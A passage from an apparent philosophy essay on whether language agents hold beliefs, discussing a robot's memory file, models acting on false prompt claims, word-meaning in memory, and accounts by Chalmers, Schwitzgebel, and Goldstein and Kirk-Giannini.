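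The agent's language model may also have information of its own. Memories reach it as text in a prompt, and Slocum and colleagues found that models often act on a false claim in a prompt but drop it when someone challenges them. If the robot's file says that cakes bake at 450°F, the robot might set the oven to 450°F but defend 350°F when challenged. It would then be hard to say which temperature it believed was right. This problem is probably smaller for sentences about where a key is, because the model's training is unlikely to contradict them.

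Finally, the English words in the file might not mean to the agent what they mean to us. If the robot's software swapped "key" and "mug" whenever it wrote to memory and swapped them back whenever it read, the robot would fetch the right objects, but someone who read the file would be wrong about where both of them were. The agent's use of a word therefore matters as well as the word's ordinary meaning. Nobody would design a robot that way, and a model trained on human text strongly tends to use words as people do, so the ordinary reading is a sensible starting point. The investigator should still check it against what the robot does.

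### Belief without a mind

Some people would reject all of these tests because they think belief requires a mind or consciousness, and that AI systems lack these. Chalmers replies that investigators can set this question aside by studying "generalised" propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind and include a thermostat's temperature reading and its target temperature. Identifying such attitudes can still help to predict and explain what a system does, which is the purpose of the thought log.

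He regards whether AI systems have genuine mental states as a separate project. He thinks several notions are close to our ordinary idea of belief, and that some disputes about which of them is really belief are partly verbal. Other disputes are substantive, because each notion has its own requirements, which a given system either meets or does not.

On Schwitzgebel's account, believing something involves being disposed to have certain conscious experiences as well as to act and reason in certain ways. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that, on this account, a language agent that acted and reasoned in the right ways but was not conscious would be a borderline case of a believer. They doubt that belief requires conscious experience. If we met intelligent aliens, they argue, we could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs while still wondering whether they were conscious.
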